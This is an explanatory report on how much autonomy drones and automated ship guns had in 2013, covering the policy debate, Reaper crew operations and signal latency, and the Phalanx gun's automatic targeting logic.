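# Autonomous drones and automated ship weapons in 2013: what the machines decided and what people decided

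## What did "a robot deciding to kill" mean in 2013?

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2013 a United Nations investigator and a new international campaign warned governments that such weapons were a danger of the near future. But armed forces had for decades owned machines that carried out part of an attack by themselves, and a few that could carry out all of it. Guns on warships could open fire on incoming missiles without an order. A small Israeli drone searched for radars and dived on them. Britain and the United States were developing prototype combat jets that could fly themselves. These machines differed from the drones then in the news, the American Predator and Reaper, whose crews flew them by remote control from the ground and fired the missiles themselves.

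Whether a machine "decided to kill" in any of these cases depends on which part of an attack counts as the decision. A machine can carry out some steps and leave others to people, and much of the disagreement in 2013 arose because people used "autonomous" for different ways of dividing those steps.

### How the question became public

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, on 19 November 2012. It reported that some military and robotics experts expected that within 20 to 30 years weapons would be able to select and attack targets on their own, and it called on states to ban such weapons by treaty before anyone built them. It argued that a robot could not read intentions well enough to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, as the law of war requires, and that after an unlawful killing it would be hard, and arguably unfair,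 to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable.

Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Mark Gubrud wrote that the Pentagon had "quietly released" it as news of the Human Rights Watch report spread, and that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of a ban.

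The directive was probably not a reply, though it came only two days later. Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces it to about 2009, when weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it would allow. Paul Scharre (2023), who later wrote a commentary on the directive's successor, led the working group that drafted the original, and that drafting would have taken more than two days.

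The UN report followed on 9 April 2013. Christof Heyns wrote it as a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, and asked states to declare national moratoria on them while a high-level panel worked out a common policy. This was a milder demand than a ban, and it rested on a milder legal argument. Heyns thought that a machine might obey the law of war in some settings, for instance if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, and break it in others. He still warned the Council, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

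Activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the same month as the report. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) says the campaign had the support of 54 non-governmental organisations by early 2015. Governments took up the subject in May 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. After a week of talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they had made no commitment to binding rules but agreed to extend the talks to 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

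### The steps of an attack

To engage a target is to attack it. Military writers call the steps that lead up to an attack the detect-to-engage sequence or, more bluntly, the kill chain. Lists of the steps vary slightly between documents. This report uses seven, and a person or a machine can perform each one.

| Step | A person | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A lookout sees a speck on the horizon | A radar registers an echo |
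| Track | A sailor plots successive positions on a chart | A computer joins successive echoes into a course and speed |
| Identify | An officer weighs height, speed and radio replies | Software compares the signal with a stored library of signatures |
| Select | A commander picks the contact to attack | A program ranks the contacts and takes the most threatening |
| Decide to fire | A commander gives the order | A program fires when preset conditions hold |
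| Fire | A gunner aims and pulls the trigger | A computer aims the gun, or a missile steers itself to the target |
| Assess | The crew looks for wreckage | The radar checks whether the target is still flying |

Real attacks mix the two columns. Scharre and Horowitz, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. A computer finds the other aircraft, usually by radar, and presents it to the pilot, who has no image of it. The pilot knows its height and speed, its response to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the general situation, and uses this information to decide whether to launch a missile. Some missiles then fly to a point in the sky, switch on their own seekers and home in on whatever they find there that fits their targeting criteria. The pilot cannot call them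 back. Machines carry out most of these steps, but a person chooses the target, and the pilot's procedures are meant to ensure that nothing else will be in the seeker's narrow field of view when it switches on.

Arrangements of this sort were seventy years old in 2013. The US Navy first used the Mk-24 "Fido" in combat in May 1943. This air-dropped torpedo listened for German submarines and steered towards the noise, and Work calls it the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions of this kind. From the late 1950s a computer network named SAGE turned reports from radars across North America into tracks and showed its operators which air defences were in range of each one, and the operators gave the orders. In 1980 the US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship. This rapid-fire gun could go through the whole sequence alone. The Navy, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, credits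 it with "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions".

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for weapons describe a person's role in this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's command before it attacks. With a human on the loop, also called supervised autonomy, the machine attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, and no person can intervene.

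A Reaper has a human in the loop. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has a human on the loop in its automatic mode, which was designed for raids too large and fast for operators to handle target by target. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive systems of this type. Weapons with nobody in or on the loop were much rarer. One was CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979 that was anchored to the deep sea floor. It did not respond to surface ships, but released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CAPTOR is an autonomous weapon in Work's classification, although the 2012 directive does not cover mines.

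The middle category caused the most trouble. Heyns pointed out that a supervisor may be unable to override the machine in practice, because it decides far faster than a person can and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind its decisions. People are then effectively out of the loop, and Heyns was ready to class such a machine as a LAR. Human Rights Watch likewise counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter. Scharre and Horowitz partly agree. They write that the supervisor may well be too late to prevent the first wrong shot but can prevent later ones, and can shut down the hardware if the software fails, because the supervisor is in the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon. The value of a human on the loop therefore depends on whether the harm comes from one shot or from several.

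The Pentagon used different categories. Its 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", and it expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that a person has already selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and home in on the target. Work describes the difference as one of order, in that a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it.

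This makes the fighter pilot's missile semi-autonomous, even though nobody can recall it. Scharre and Horowitz classify such missiles as "in the loop" because a person chose the target before launch. Under these definitions, being in the loop depends on who picks the target, so a weapon can have a human in the loop even if nobody can recall it for minutes or even hours.

The phrase "specific target groups" widens the category further. Work's example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It glides to a group of vehicles and scatters 40 small charges, each of which uses its own laser and infrared sensors to choose a vehicle to strike. A person picks the column of tanks but not the individual tank, and the Pentagon considers that sufficient. The limits of such a group were vague until the Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023),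 defined the term to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision's only other change to the definition of an autonomous weapon was to drop the word "human" before "operator".

The word "select" is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch defines weapons with a human in the loop as robots that can "select targets" and attack them only on a human command, so selecting can mean little more than proposing. The 2012 directive defines target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". A machine that marks a truck on a screen and waits for approval has selected it in the first sense but not the second. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found that the term "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning. Around the same time, a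 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and Heyns started from nearly the same written definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. But Human Rights Watch held that no fully autonomous weapon existed, even though its own report described guns that fired on their own. It reconciled the two using a distinction from Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and leading critic of autonomous weapons.

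In Sharkey's terms, a robot is automatic if it works through a fixed series of steps, programmed beforehand, in surroundings that people have arranged for it. An example is a robot arm that paints cars, where each car arrives in the same place and the arm makes the same strokes. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in an open and unstructured environment and adjusts its movements to what its sensors report. Human Rights Watch used this distinction to class the Phalanx and similar weapons as automatic, a step toward autonomy. Heyns made the same distinction and argued that it matters because a machine in an open environment meets situations that nobody planned for, so its actions may ultimately be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous machines.

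The distinction is sound for car factories, but it is less clear whether it fits weapons. The sky around a warship holds fewer kinds of object than a city street, and the rules for what counts as a threat there can be fairly simple. But airliners and friendly aircraft also fly through it, and no one arranges them in advance. Scharre and Horowitz draw the line elsewhere. They describe a scale that runs from "automatic" devices such as toasters and tripwires, through rule-based "automated" systems, to "autonomous" machines whose behaviour one cannot directly predict by reading their code. They put self-driving cars in the middle group, whereas a car that finds its way through traffic would be autonomous under Sharkey's definition.

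They argue more convincingly that this scale measures how complicated a machine is, not how much people have handed over to it. A mine and a toaster are both simple switches that work with nobody in the loop, but the mine kills people. Calling a weapon automatic therefore describes how predictable it is and leaves open whether a person chose the target.

In 2013, a robot "deciding to kill" meant that its program, not a person, chose which target to strike and when. People could use the phrase without believing that machines have minds. Heyns wrote that "autonomous", applied to robots, means nothing like free will or moral agency, and that people would stay in a "wider loop" because they would program the goals and decide when to switch the weapon on.

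### The six systems in the UN report

Heyns wrote that "robots with full lethal autonomy have not yet been deployed", while allowing that secrecy covered much of their development. The report then listed six systems with "various degrees of autonomy and lethality" as already in use:

- The Phalanx, which Heyns placed on US "Aegis-class cruisers", automatically detects, tracks and attacks anti-ship missiles and aircraft. (Aegis is the name of a separate combat system, the computers that join a ship's radars, operators and weapons.)
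- The US Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, can automatically destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.
- Israel's Harpy is a "fire-and-forget" weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters.
- Britain's Taranis, a prototype jet drone, can search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but can attack only when mission command authorises it. It can also defend itself against enemy aircraft.
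- The X-47B, a fighter-size prototype that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, was to demonstrate autonomous navigation and autonomous launch and landing on aircraft carriers.
- Samsung Techwin's guard robots, in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, detect targets with infrared sensors. People operate them, but they have an "automatic mode".

Two of the six systems listed were unarmed prototypes, and the X-47B entry describes autonomous flight but not target selection. The Phalanx and Harpy entries describe machines that go from detecting a target to attacking it, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that full lethal autonomy had not arrived. The sourcing is also weak. Three entries cite popular websites, two cite the manufacturer and one cites a US defence archive. The list is good evidence of what the public could read about these weapons in 2013, but weaker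 evidence of how they worked.

The two land systems show how hard it could be to classify a weapon even with more detail. C-RAM is a Phalanx moved ashore, with the same six-barrelled 20 mm gun. The US Army first deployed it to bases in Iraq in 2005. According to Human Rights Watch, 22 systems reportedly made more than 100 successful intercepts and gave troops more than 2,000 warnings. An Army publication describes a human operator who certifies each target, which would put a person in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator "really only exercises veto power", has half a second to use it, and seldom wants to contradict the machine, which would put a person on the loop at best. Psychologists call that reluctance automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

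The Korean sentry gun was the only system listed as a weapon for guarding ground against people. South Korea installed the robots, which Human Rights Watch calls SGR-1s, along the border for testing in 2010. Each cost $200,000. Heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and they alert a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the intruder through the robot and decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch states that the gun cannot fire without a human command, but it also cites an engineering journal's report of an automatic mode in which the robot "can make the decision". Scharre and Horowitz found the same contradiction in 2015. Some of their sources said the gun could attack on its own under supervision, while others insisted that a person had to authorise every shot. They recorded both accounts without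 choosing between them.

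## What did Predator and Reaper drones do without their crews?

Without their crews, Predators and Reapers could stay in the air, follow a route and fly home, but they could not attack anyone. The public sources agree on this, though they disagree about the Korean sentry gun. Even Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the drones then in use depended on a person for the final decision to fire.

### Two crews and a satellite

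The Reaper is a propeller aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan that can stay airborne for 18 hours or more. British Reapers carried up to four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound laser-guided bombs, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). The Predator was its smaller predecessor. On both types, a pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and a sensor operator works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. They sit at screens in a ground control station, which may be on another continent. The Royal Air Force's 39 Squadron flew its Reapers over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada.

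A second crew beside the runway handles takeoff and landing. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes one such unit in Southwest Asia, a little after 2013. Its pilot and sensor operator inspect the aircraft, run the checklists and take off. A crew in the United States then takes control, flies the mission and brings the Predator back to the airspace near the base, where the local crew takes over again and lands it. The US Air Force calls this "remote split operations", and Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* still gives it as the main way of operating the Reaper.

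The two crews use different radio links. The local crew has a direct link, which works only while nothing blocks the line between station and aircraft. An Air Force plan for the Predator, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the link's range as about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres). Beyond that, commands go by satellite. The aircraft sends much more data than it receives. As CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* explains, it has to send its surveillance video, a second video from its nose so that the pilot can see ahead, and readings such as position, direction and wind speed.

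"Unmanned" is a poor description of the whole system. The British ministry estimated that a single American orbit, one aircraft kept on station around the clock, typically took 168 airmen, 52 of them in analytical posts. The RAF's Reaper operation needed 152 people, 49 of them at the forward base. According to a British briefing note that the trade news site UAS Vision (2013) published in February, 39 Squadron had more people per aircraft than a traditional fast-jet squadron. The US Air Force was aiming for 65 simultaneous patrols and said it needed 1,750 pilots for them, or about 27 for each aircraft in the air.

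### What the delay ruled out

Communications satellites usually orbit 35,786 kilometres above the equator. At that height a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so appears to stay still in the sky, which makes it easy to keep an antenna pointed at it. A command sent from the ground to the satellite and down to the aircraft travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light (300,000 kilometres per second). The picture showing the result has to make the same trip in reverse, so a pilot waits at least 0.48 seconds to see the effect of moving the stick. Better equipment cannot shorten this delay while the satellite stays at that height.

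Real delays were longer, partly because computers need time to compress and decompress the video. Nevada and Afghanistan are also on nearly opposite sides of the globe, so no single satellite of this kind is in view of both, and the signal has to travel part of the way through ground networks. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for satellite-controlled flights, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip. SatNews (2009) reported a delay of 2 seconds, which fits the top of that range. *A Division of Labor*, an early account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a Predator squadron commander who spoke of six seconds. Neither report explains exactly what its figure measured, and six seconds looks too long to be typical of 2013.

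Even a two-second delay is too long for landing. If a gust tips the wing just above the runway, the pilot corrects, sees no effect, and corrects again, and the two corrections arrive together. The problem was worse for the Predator because it was light and easily disturbed by crosswinds. US Navy engineers in Maryland crashed hundreds of simulated Predators and smaller Pioneer drones while looking for the delay at which operators lost control (Milliman, *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*). The Air Force kept a crew at the runway because of the delay. The squadron commander who spoke of six seconds called it the only reason the crews in the United States did not fly the entire mission.

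The control delay also rules out a dogfight. Thirtyacre had 29 experienced fighter pilots fly 348 simulated duels with varying delays between the controls and the aircraft, and scored their final positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind, pointing at it). A round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score in the high-speed duels by 0.406. Thirtyacre estimates that a pilot whose score fell that much would probably lose to an equal pilot in an equal aircraft. The simulated aircraft was an agile fighter, which a Reaper is not, so the experiment isolates the effect of the delay but is weak evidence of how a Reaper itself would fare.

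Signal delay matters little when a crew is watching a house, because the house does not move. If the picture is a second old and the next command takes a second to arrive, a person walking has gone less than three metres in that time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour has gone 28 metres, far enough to put a hand-steered laser on empty road. Crews could hit moving vehicles, but they had to aim ahead of what they saw or let the camera do some of the tracking.

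### What the aircraft could do alone

Crews could not correct every wobble by satellite, so the aircraft had to keep itself steady. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that most unmanned aircraft already had enough automation for people to operate them without continuously piloting them. These aircraft could hold a height and follow a route. The crew entered waypoints or a point to circle, and the autopilot flew the course while the pilot watched the instruments and changed the plan when the mission changed.

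Some of the surveillance was automated too. The Reaper's radar has a mode that picks out moving objects on the ground, which covers a small part of detection. A camera can also follow an object by itself once the operator marks it on the screen. Software searches each new frame for the same pattern and turns the camera to keep it in the centre. The British ministry lists target tracking among the camera modes of the Army's Hermes 450, a smaller unarmed drone, but not in its entry on the Reaper. The tracker follows a shape or a patch of heat, so if the car it is following passes under a bridge and a different one comes out, a person has to notice the switch.

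The Predator and Reaper, the best-known armed drones, still needed a crew at the runway to take off and land. The Hermes 450 did both automatically, using a satellite-navigation system, and the Army's next drone, Watchkeeper, could fly an entire pre-programmed mission from take-off to landing. A 2013 Pentagon briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, lists automated take-off and landing among the autonomous functions of unmanned aircraft in general.

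Predator and Reaper drones acted most independently when they lost the link to their crews. The aircraft detected the loss and switched to a plan that people had loaded in advance, such as circling while it tried to reconnect or returning to base. The US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board warned in April 2011 of "link vulnerabilities, and lost-link events", and noted that the means to jam commercial satellite links were widely available, according to UAS Vision.

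An aircraft that lost contact with its crew flew for minutes or hours with nobody in control, possibly carrying live missiles. It could fly without the crew, but firing required a command from them, which could no longer reach it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made this limit a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft. A weapon that loses contact must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

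People did almost all the interpretation of drone video. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) describes staff watching most of the video live and then storing it without ever fully analysing it. It quotes General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complaining that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" to find one target. Cartwright called this a waste of manpower, and the roadmap calls for software to take over much of the work.

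### One missile, from finding a person to impact

On most flights, the crew watched and reported without firing a weapon. Reapers used a weapon on 192 sorties in 2013, or 7.42 per cent of the total, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank. By 2016 the share was 26.8 per cent.

Suppose a Reaper is supporting troops in Afghanistan. It circles on autopilot while its infrared camera turns differences in heat into a picture, and a bright shape appears beside a wall. The sensor operator or an analyst recognizes that the shape is a person. The sensor operator keeps the camera on that person, by hand or with a tracker, and the pilot moves the orbit so that the wall does not block the view.

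People did the identification, which was the slow part. They looked at what a person was carrying, where the person had come from and who else was nearby, and compared this with radio reports and other intelligence. No software on board decided whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. The UK Ministry of Defence noted that British Reaper crews worked under the same rules of engagement as crews of manned aircraft, but could stay over a target long enough to check it repeatedly, possibly with legal advisers.

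People also select the target and decide to fire, and they usually share the decision. In an account published by Air Force Reserve Command, a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who directs air strikes for the troops, confirms the target and clears the crew to attack. The crew goes through its checklists, and then the pilot squeezes the trigger. The signal takes at least a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, which releases the Hellfire missile.

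After launch, the missile steers itself towards laser light reflected from the target. A laser on the Reaper shines invisible, coded pulses at the target, and some of the light scatters upwards. A sensor in the missile's nose detects pulses with the right code, and the missile moves its fins to keep flying towards them. The sensor operator holds the laser's crosshairs on the target until impact. The missile does not search for people or compare what it detects with a stored description, as a radar-hunting weapon does, so it would follow the laser to the wrong car as accurately as to the right one.

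People can sometimes still prevent the strike after launch. Nellis Air Force Base describes two ways to stop an attack that a controller has already approved. The controller can call an abort before release, in which case the crew does not fire, or after release if, for example, a civilian walks into view. The missile follows the laser, so the sensor operator can steer it to empty ground by moving the laser spot there. But the flight lasts well under a minute, and with a two-second delay nobody in Nevada can react to anything that happens in the last two seconds. Afterwards the crew uses the same cameras to see what the missile hit.

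A person makes every important choice in this sequence, but makes it from video. The British ministry pointed out that a remote pilot relies entirely on the aircraft's sensors to know what is happening around it, and that legal reviewers need to know what the screens do and do not show. Having a human make the decision does not guarantee that the person in the video was a fighter.

### What the two governments promised

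The U.S. Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap sets out four levels of autonomy, from "human operated", where a person makes all the decisions, to "fully autonomous", where a system turns goals into tasks without human interaction. The department put armed unmanned systems at the lowest level for decisions to attack. A person chose both whether to use force and which target to strike. By contrast, the department wrote, some defensive systems on crewed ships and at bases had for decades included modes in which people only supervised. It promised that decisions about force and targets in unmanned systems would stay under human control "for the foreseeable future".

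But the same document also says the department "envisions" unmanned forces operating alongside crewed ones "while gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required". Human Rights Watch quoted this sentence as evidence of a trend toward less human control. The sentence also appears in the next edition, which covers 2013 to 2038, and *Rise of Autonomous Vehicles Impact on Maritime Ops* (Galdorisi, 2021) quotes it from there.

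The two statements are compatible if the reduction does not extend to the decision to fire, and most of the plans were for other work. The main motive was staffing. The department wanted an operator to "work the mission" rather than "work the system", and hoped that groups of drones would eventually coordinate among themselves. Software would flag changes in a scene, recognise possible targets, match faces and pick out particular words or voices in intercepted calls. Doing some of this on board would also reduce the load on the satellite link, because live video takes about ten times as much capacity as the commands that control the aircraft.

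These aids come before the decision and can shape it. If a program flags one man in a crowd and ignores the rest, a person still decides whether to fire, but the program has selected whom that person considers. This is selection in the weaker of the two senses that "select" had in 2013. The roadmap addressed part of this danger. It warned that autonomy could draw human attention away from oversight in matters with lethal consequences, and that a program which is very good at one problem may "fail badly" in a situation its designers had not planned for.

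The UK Ministry of Defence made a similar promise, writing that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons, but that it was looking to increase automation where this would make systems more effective. It expected pressure to let one operator oversee several aircraft. Once a drone could search an area and report targets to a supervisor, the ministry wrote, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system could be shown to apply the law of war properly, but it expected proving this to be difficult and extremely expensive.

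The ministry's definition of "autonomous" makes the promise harder to interpret. An aircraft counted as autonomous only if it understood "higher level intent" and grasped the situation as well as a human. Nothing in service or in development came close, so the ministry could truthfully say that none of these aircraft was autonomous. But a drone that found and attacked people by following complicated rules would also have counted as merely automated. Only the sentence about the weapons chain protected the human decision, and it began with "currently". Human Rights Watch called such statements laudable but noted that they did not preclude a change of policy.

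The British note was not settled policy either. Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, explains that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine, and the note's preface describes its purpose as energising debate. The UK Ministry of Defence replaced the note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, which it has since withdrawn in favour of a general publication on air power.

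### Reapers in 2026

The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. The Reaper is still in service, and the largest change since 2013 is in take-off and landing, which once needed a second crew. The manufacturer, General Atomics, first took off and landed the MQ-9B, a newer version, by satellite in January 2018, with the crew hundreds of miles away (AIN's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery of Its Latest UAV* (2018)). In 2021, an Air Force test squadron showed that the standard Reaper could also take off and land without local control. The autopilot now flies the take-off and landing while a distant crew monitors it, so a pilot doesn't have to steer with a two-second delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the training wing teaches this method to all its students in a simulator, and that a deployment that used to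 need about 55 maintainers can now manage with 10.

The delay may shrink. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* describes a Reaper test flight that used satellites in low orbit, and early results showed a significantly shorter delay. This is because a command sent through a satellite 1,000 kilometres overhead travels about 2,000 kilometres instead of 72,000. Most of the remaining delay comes from the equipment.

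People still fire the Reaper's weapons. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that Reapers had fired small laser-guided rockets over a Nevada test range, some at airborne targets. Its *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate APKWS on MQ-9A Reaper* (2026) credits the aircraft's crews with every shot. The rockets are meant for Iran's Shahed attack drones. A Shahed costs roughly $30,000 and a rocket $25,000 to $40,000, whereas US fighters had been using missiles that cost a million dollars or more. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) estimates that two dozen Reapers have been lost in the war with Iran since February, out of nearly 40 US aircraft lost. The British Ministry of Defence had warned in 2011 that drones relying on sensors and radio links might be easier to shoot down than crewed aircraft, and that a remote pilot might not know where an attack was coming from.

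## How does the Phalanx gun decide to fire?

In automatic mode, the Phalanx's computer opens fire on any radar contact that meets a few conditions about distance, direction and speed, unless a member of the crew stops it. The conditions do not include what the contact is or whether anyone is inside it. A Reaper, by contrast, can fire only when its crew commands it to.

The Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a short-range gun or missile launcher that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Navies began to want such weapons after October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Until then, according to a history of the Phalanx on the naval reference site NavWeaps, fleets had prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft and had no defence against small, fast missiles flying low over the water. General Dynamics, an American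 arms manufacturer, built an automatic naval version of a gun that the US Army already used against aircraft. In 1975 testers fired several kinds of missile at a prototype on an empty hulk, and the gun destroyed them all before they reached the ship, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. The first production guns went aboard the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980.

### One gun, two radars and a computer

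Everything the Phalanx needs to find and shoot at a target sits on one mount, 4.7 metres high and weighing about six tonnes. A white dome at the top covers the search radar, which scans for targets all around the ship. On the original model, its antenna turned 90 times a minute. The tracking radar below it covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures a single target's position far more precisely. The computer uses data from both radars to aim the gun.

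The gun has six 20 mm barrels that spin together and fire in turn, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. A drum underneath holds the ammunition, and electric motors can swing the latest version of the gun through 115 degrees in a second. The ship supplies electricity, cooling water and a compass heading. The mount can use information from the ship's other radars and computers but works without them, so the Navy could also bolt it onto supply ships that had few sensors.

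### From the first echo to the last bullet

When a missile flies towards a ship whose Phalanx is loaded and in automatic mode, the search radar registers an echo at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres). On the original model, a new echo arrives every two-thirds of a second, during which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 200 metres. The computer joins these echoes into a track, tests whether the track is a threat, and ranks it against any others. It can handle six threats at a time and generally starts with the one that will reach the ship soonest.

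The tracking radar locks on to the missile at about 9 kilometres, and the gun opens fire at about 3.6 kilometres. The bullets are darts of tungsten or, in older ammunition, depleted uranium, and contain no explosive. They can stop a missile by setting off its warhead or by making holes in its body so that the rushing air tears it apart.

The computer also decides when to stop. It counts the missile as destroyed if the echo disappears or the missile's speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing. In this mode the machine performs all seven steps of the detect-to-engage sequence.

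### The tests for a target

The identification step is the simplest part. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the questions that the Phalanx program applies to each contact:

- Is the contact getting closer to the ship?
- Will it hit the ship if it follows its predicted path?
- Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum?

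The gun fires only if the answer to all three questions is yes. SIPRI took the list from the NavWeaps history, but the two versions differ on the contact's path. The NavWeaps condition is wider, covering any contact that could manoeuvre to hit the ship. An aircraft on course to pass a kilometre to one side fails SIPRI's test, but it may meet the NavWeaps condition because it could still turn towards the ship. The NavWeaps version is probably closer to the real program, because SIPRI was summarising it. The Navy has not published the code, which may well contain further conditions.

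Neither version checks whether an aircraft is friendly. Many longer-range air-defence systems do this with "identification, friend or foe", or IFF, which sends out a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. SIPRI found that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons and noted that it can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken.

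A friendly jet flying low and straight towards the ship at 250 metres a second could therefore pass every test. People have to prevent this, either by keeping friendly aircraft away from the ship or by taking the gun out of automatic mode before the aircraft arrive. According to SIPRI, forces generally also give their air-defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use them to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot.

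This way of recognising a threat is old. SIPRI traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed during the Second World War. It found that the operating principle had not changed since. Radars and computers have become much better at measuring how an object moves, but a program that uses only movement data still cannot distinguish a missile from an aircraft moving the same way.

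### How the gun corrects its aim

Hitting a missile is harder than classifying it. An aiming error of a tenth of a degree puts the bullets 1.7 metres off target at a range of one kilometre, and an anti-ship missile is usually well under a metre thick. For most guns, a computer predicts where the target will be when the bullets arrive, allows for wind and the ship's motion, and points the barrel there. If any of these estimates is slightly wrong, every bullet misses by about the same amount.

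The Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, a method called closed-loop spotting. Its tracking radar follows both the incoming missile and the outgoing bullets. The computer measures the gap between them, moves the gun to close it, and measures again.

NavWeaps states that the third bullet fired is usually on target. Spotting cannot explain that, because at 3,000 rounds a minute the third bullet leaves the barrel 0.04 seconds after the first, when the first has flown only about 45 metres. If this claim is right, the initial aim must be very good, and spotting improves the aim for the rest of the burst.

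Corrections take time to have an effect because new bullets need about a second to fly the first kilometre. This is probably one reason the gun opens fire at about 3,600 metres when its maximum effective range is only 1,490. Another is that the missile keeps moving while the bullets are in the air. Even if a bullet kept its full muzzle speed of 1,113 metres a second, it would need 1.3 seconds to fly 1,490 metres. A missile approaching at 680 metres a second covers about 900 metres in that time, so to hit it at 1,490 metres, the gun has to fire when it is about 2,400 metres away.

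### Automatic and manual mode

The crew can choose how much of this sequence to leave to the computer. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target, fires and evaluates the result by itself. In manual mode, it searches, tracks and tests contacts in the same way, but once it identifies a threat, it shows a "recommend fire" signal and waits for the operator to fire.

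In automatic mode, the Phalanx can fire without an operator's approval while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop it, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's 2012 definition. It doesn't count as one in manual mode, because a human "in the loop" decides whether to fire. But the program still chooses which contacts to recommend, and an operator with no other source of information can do little more than accept its recommendations.

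Operators control the gun from a panel in the combat information centre, where the crew follows the radar picture and directs the ship's weapons. A second panel, near the gun, is mainly for checking the equipment. Early mounts had a crew of three. Later ones may need only one person to watch them, but changing the ammunition takes at least two more.

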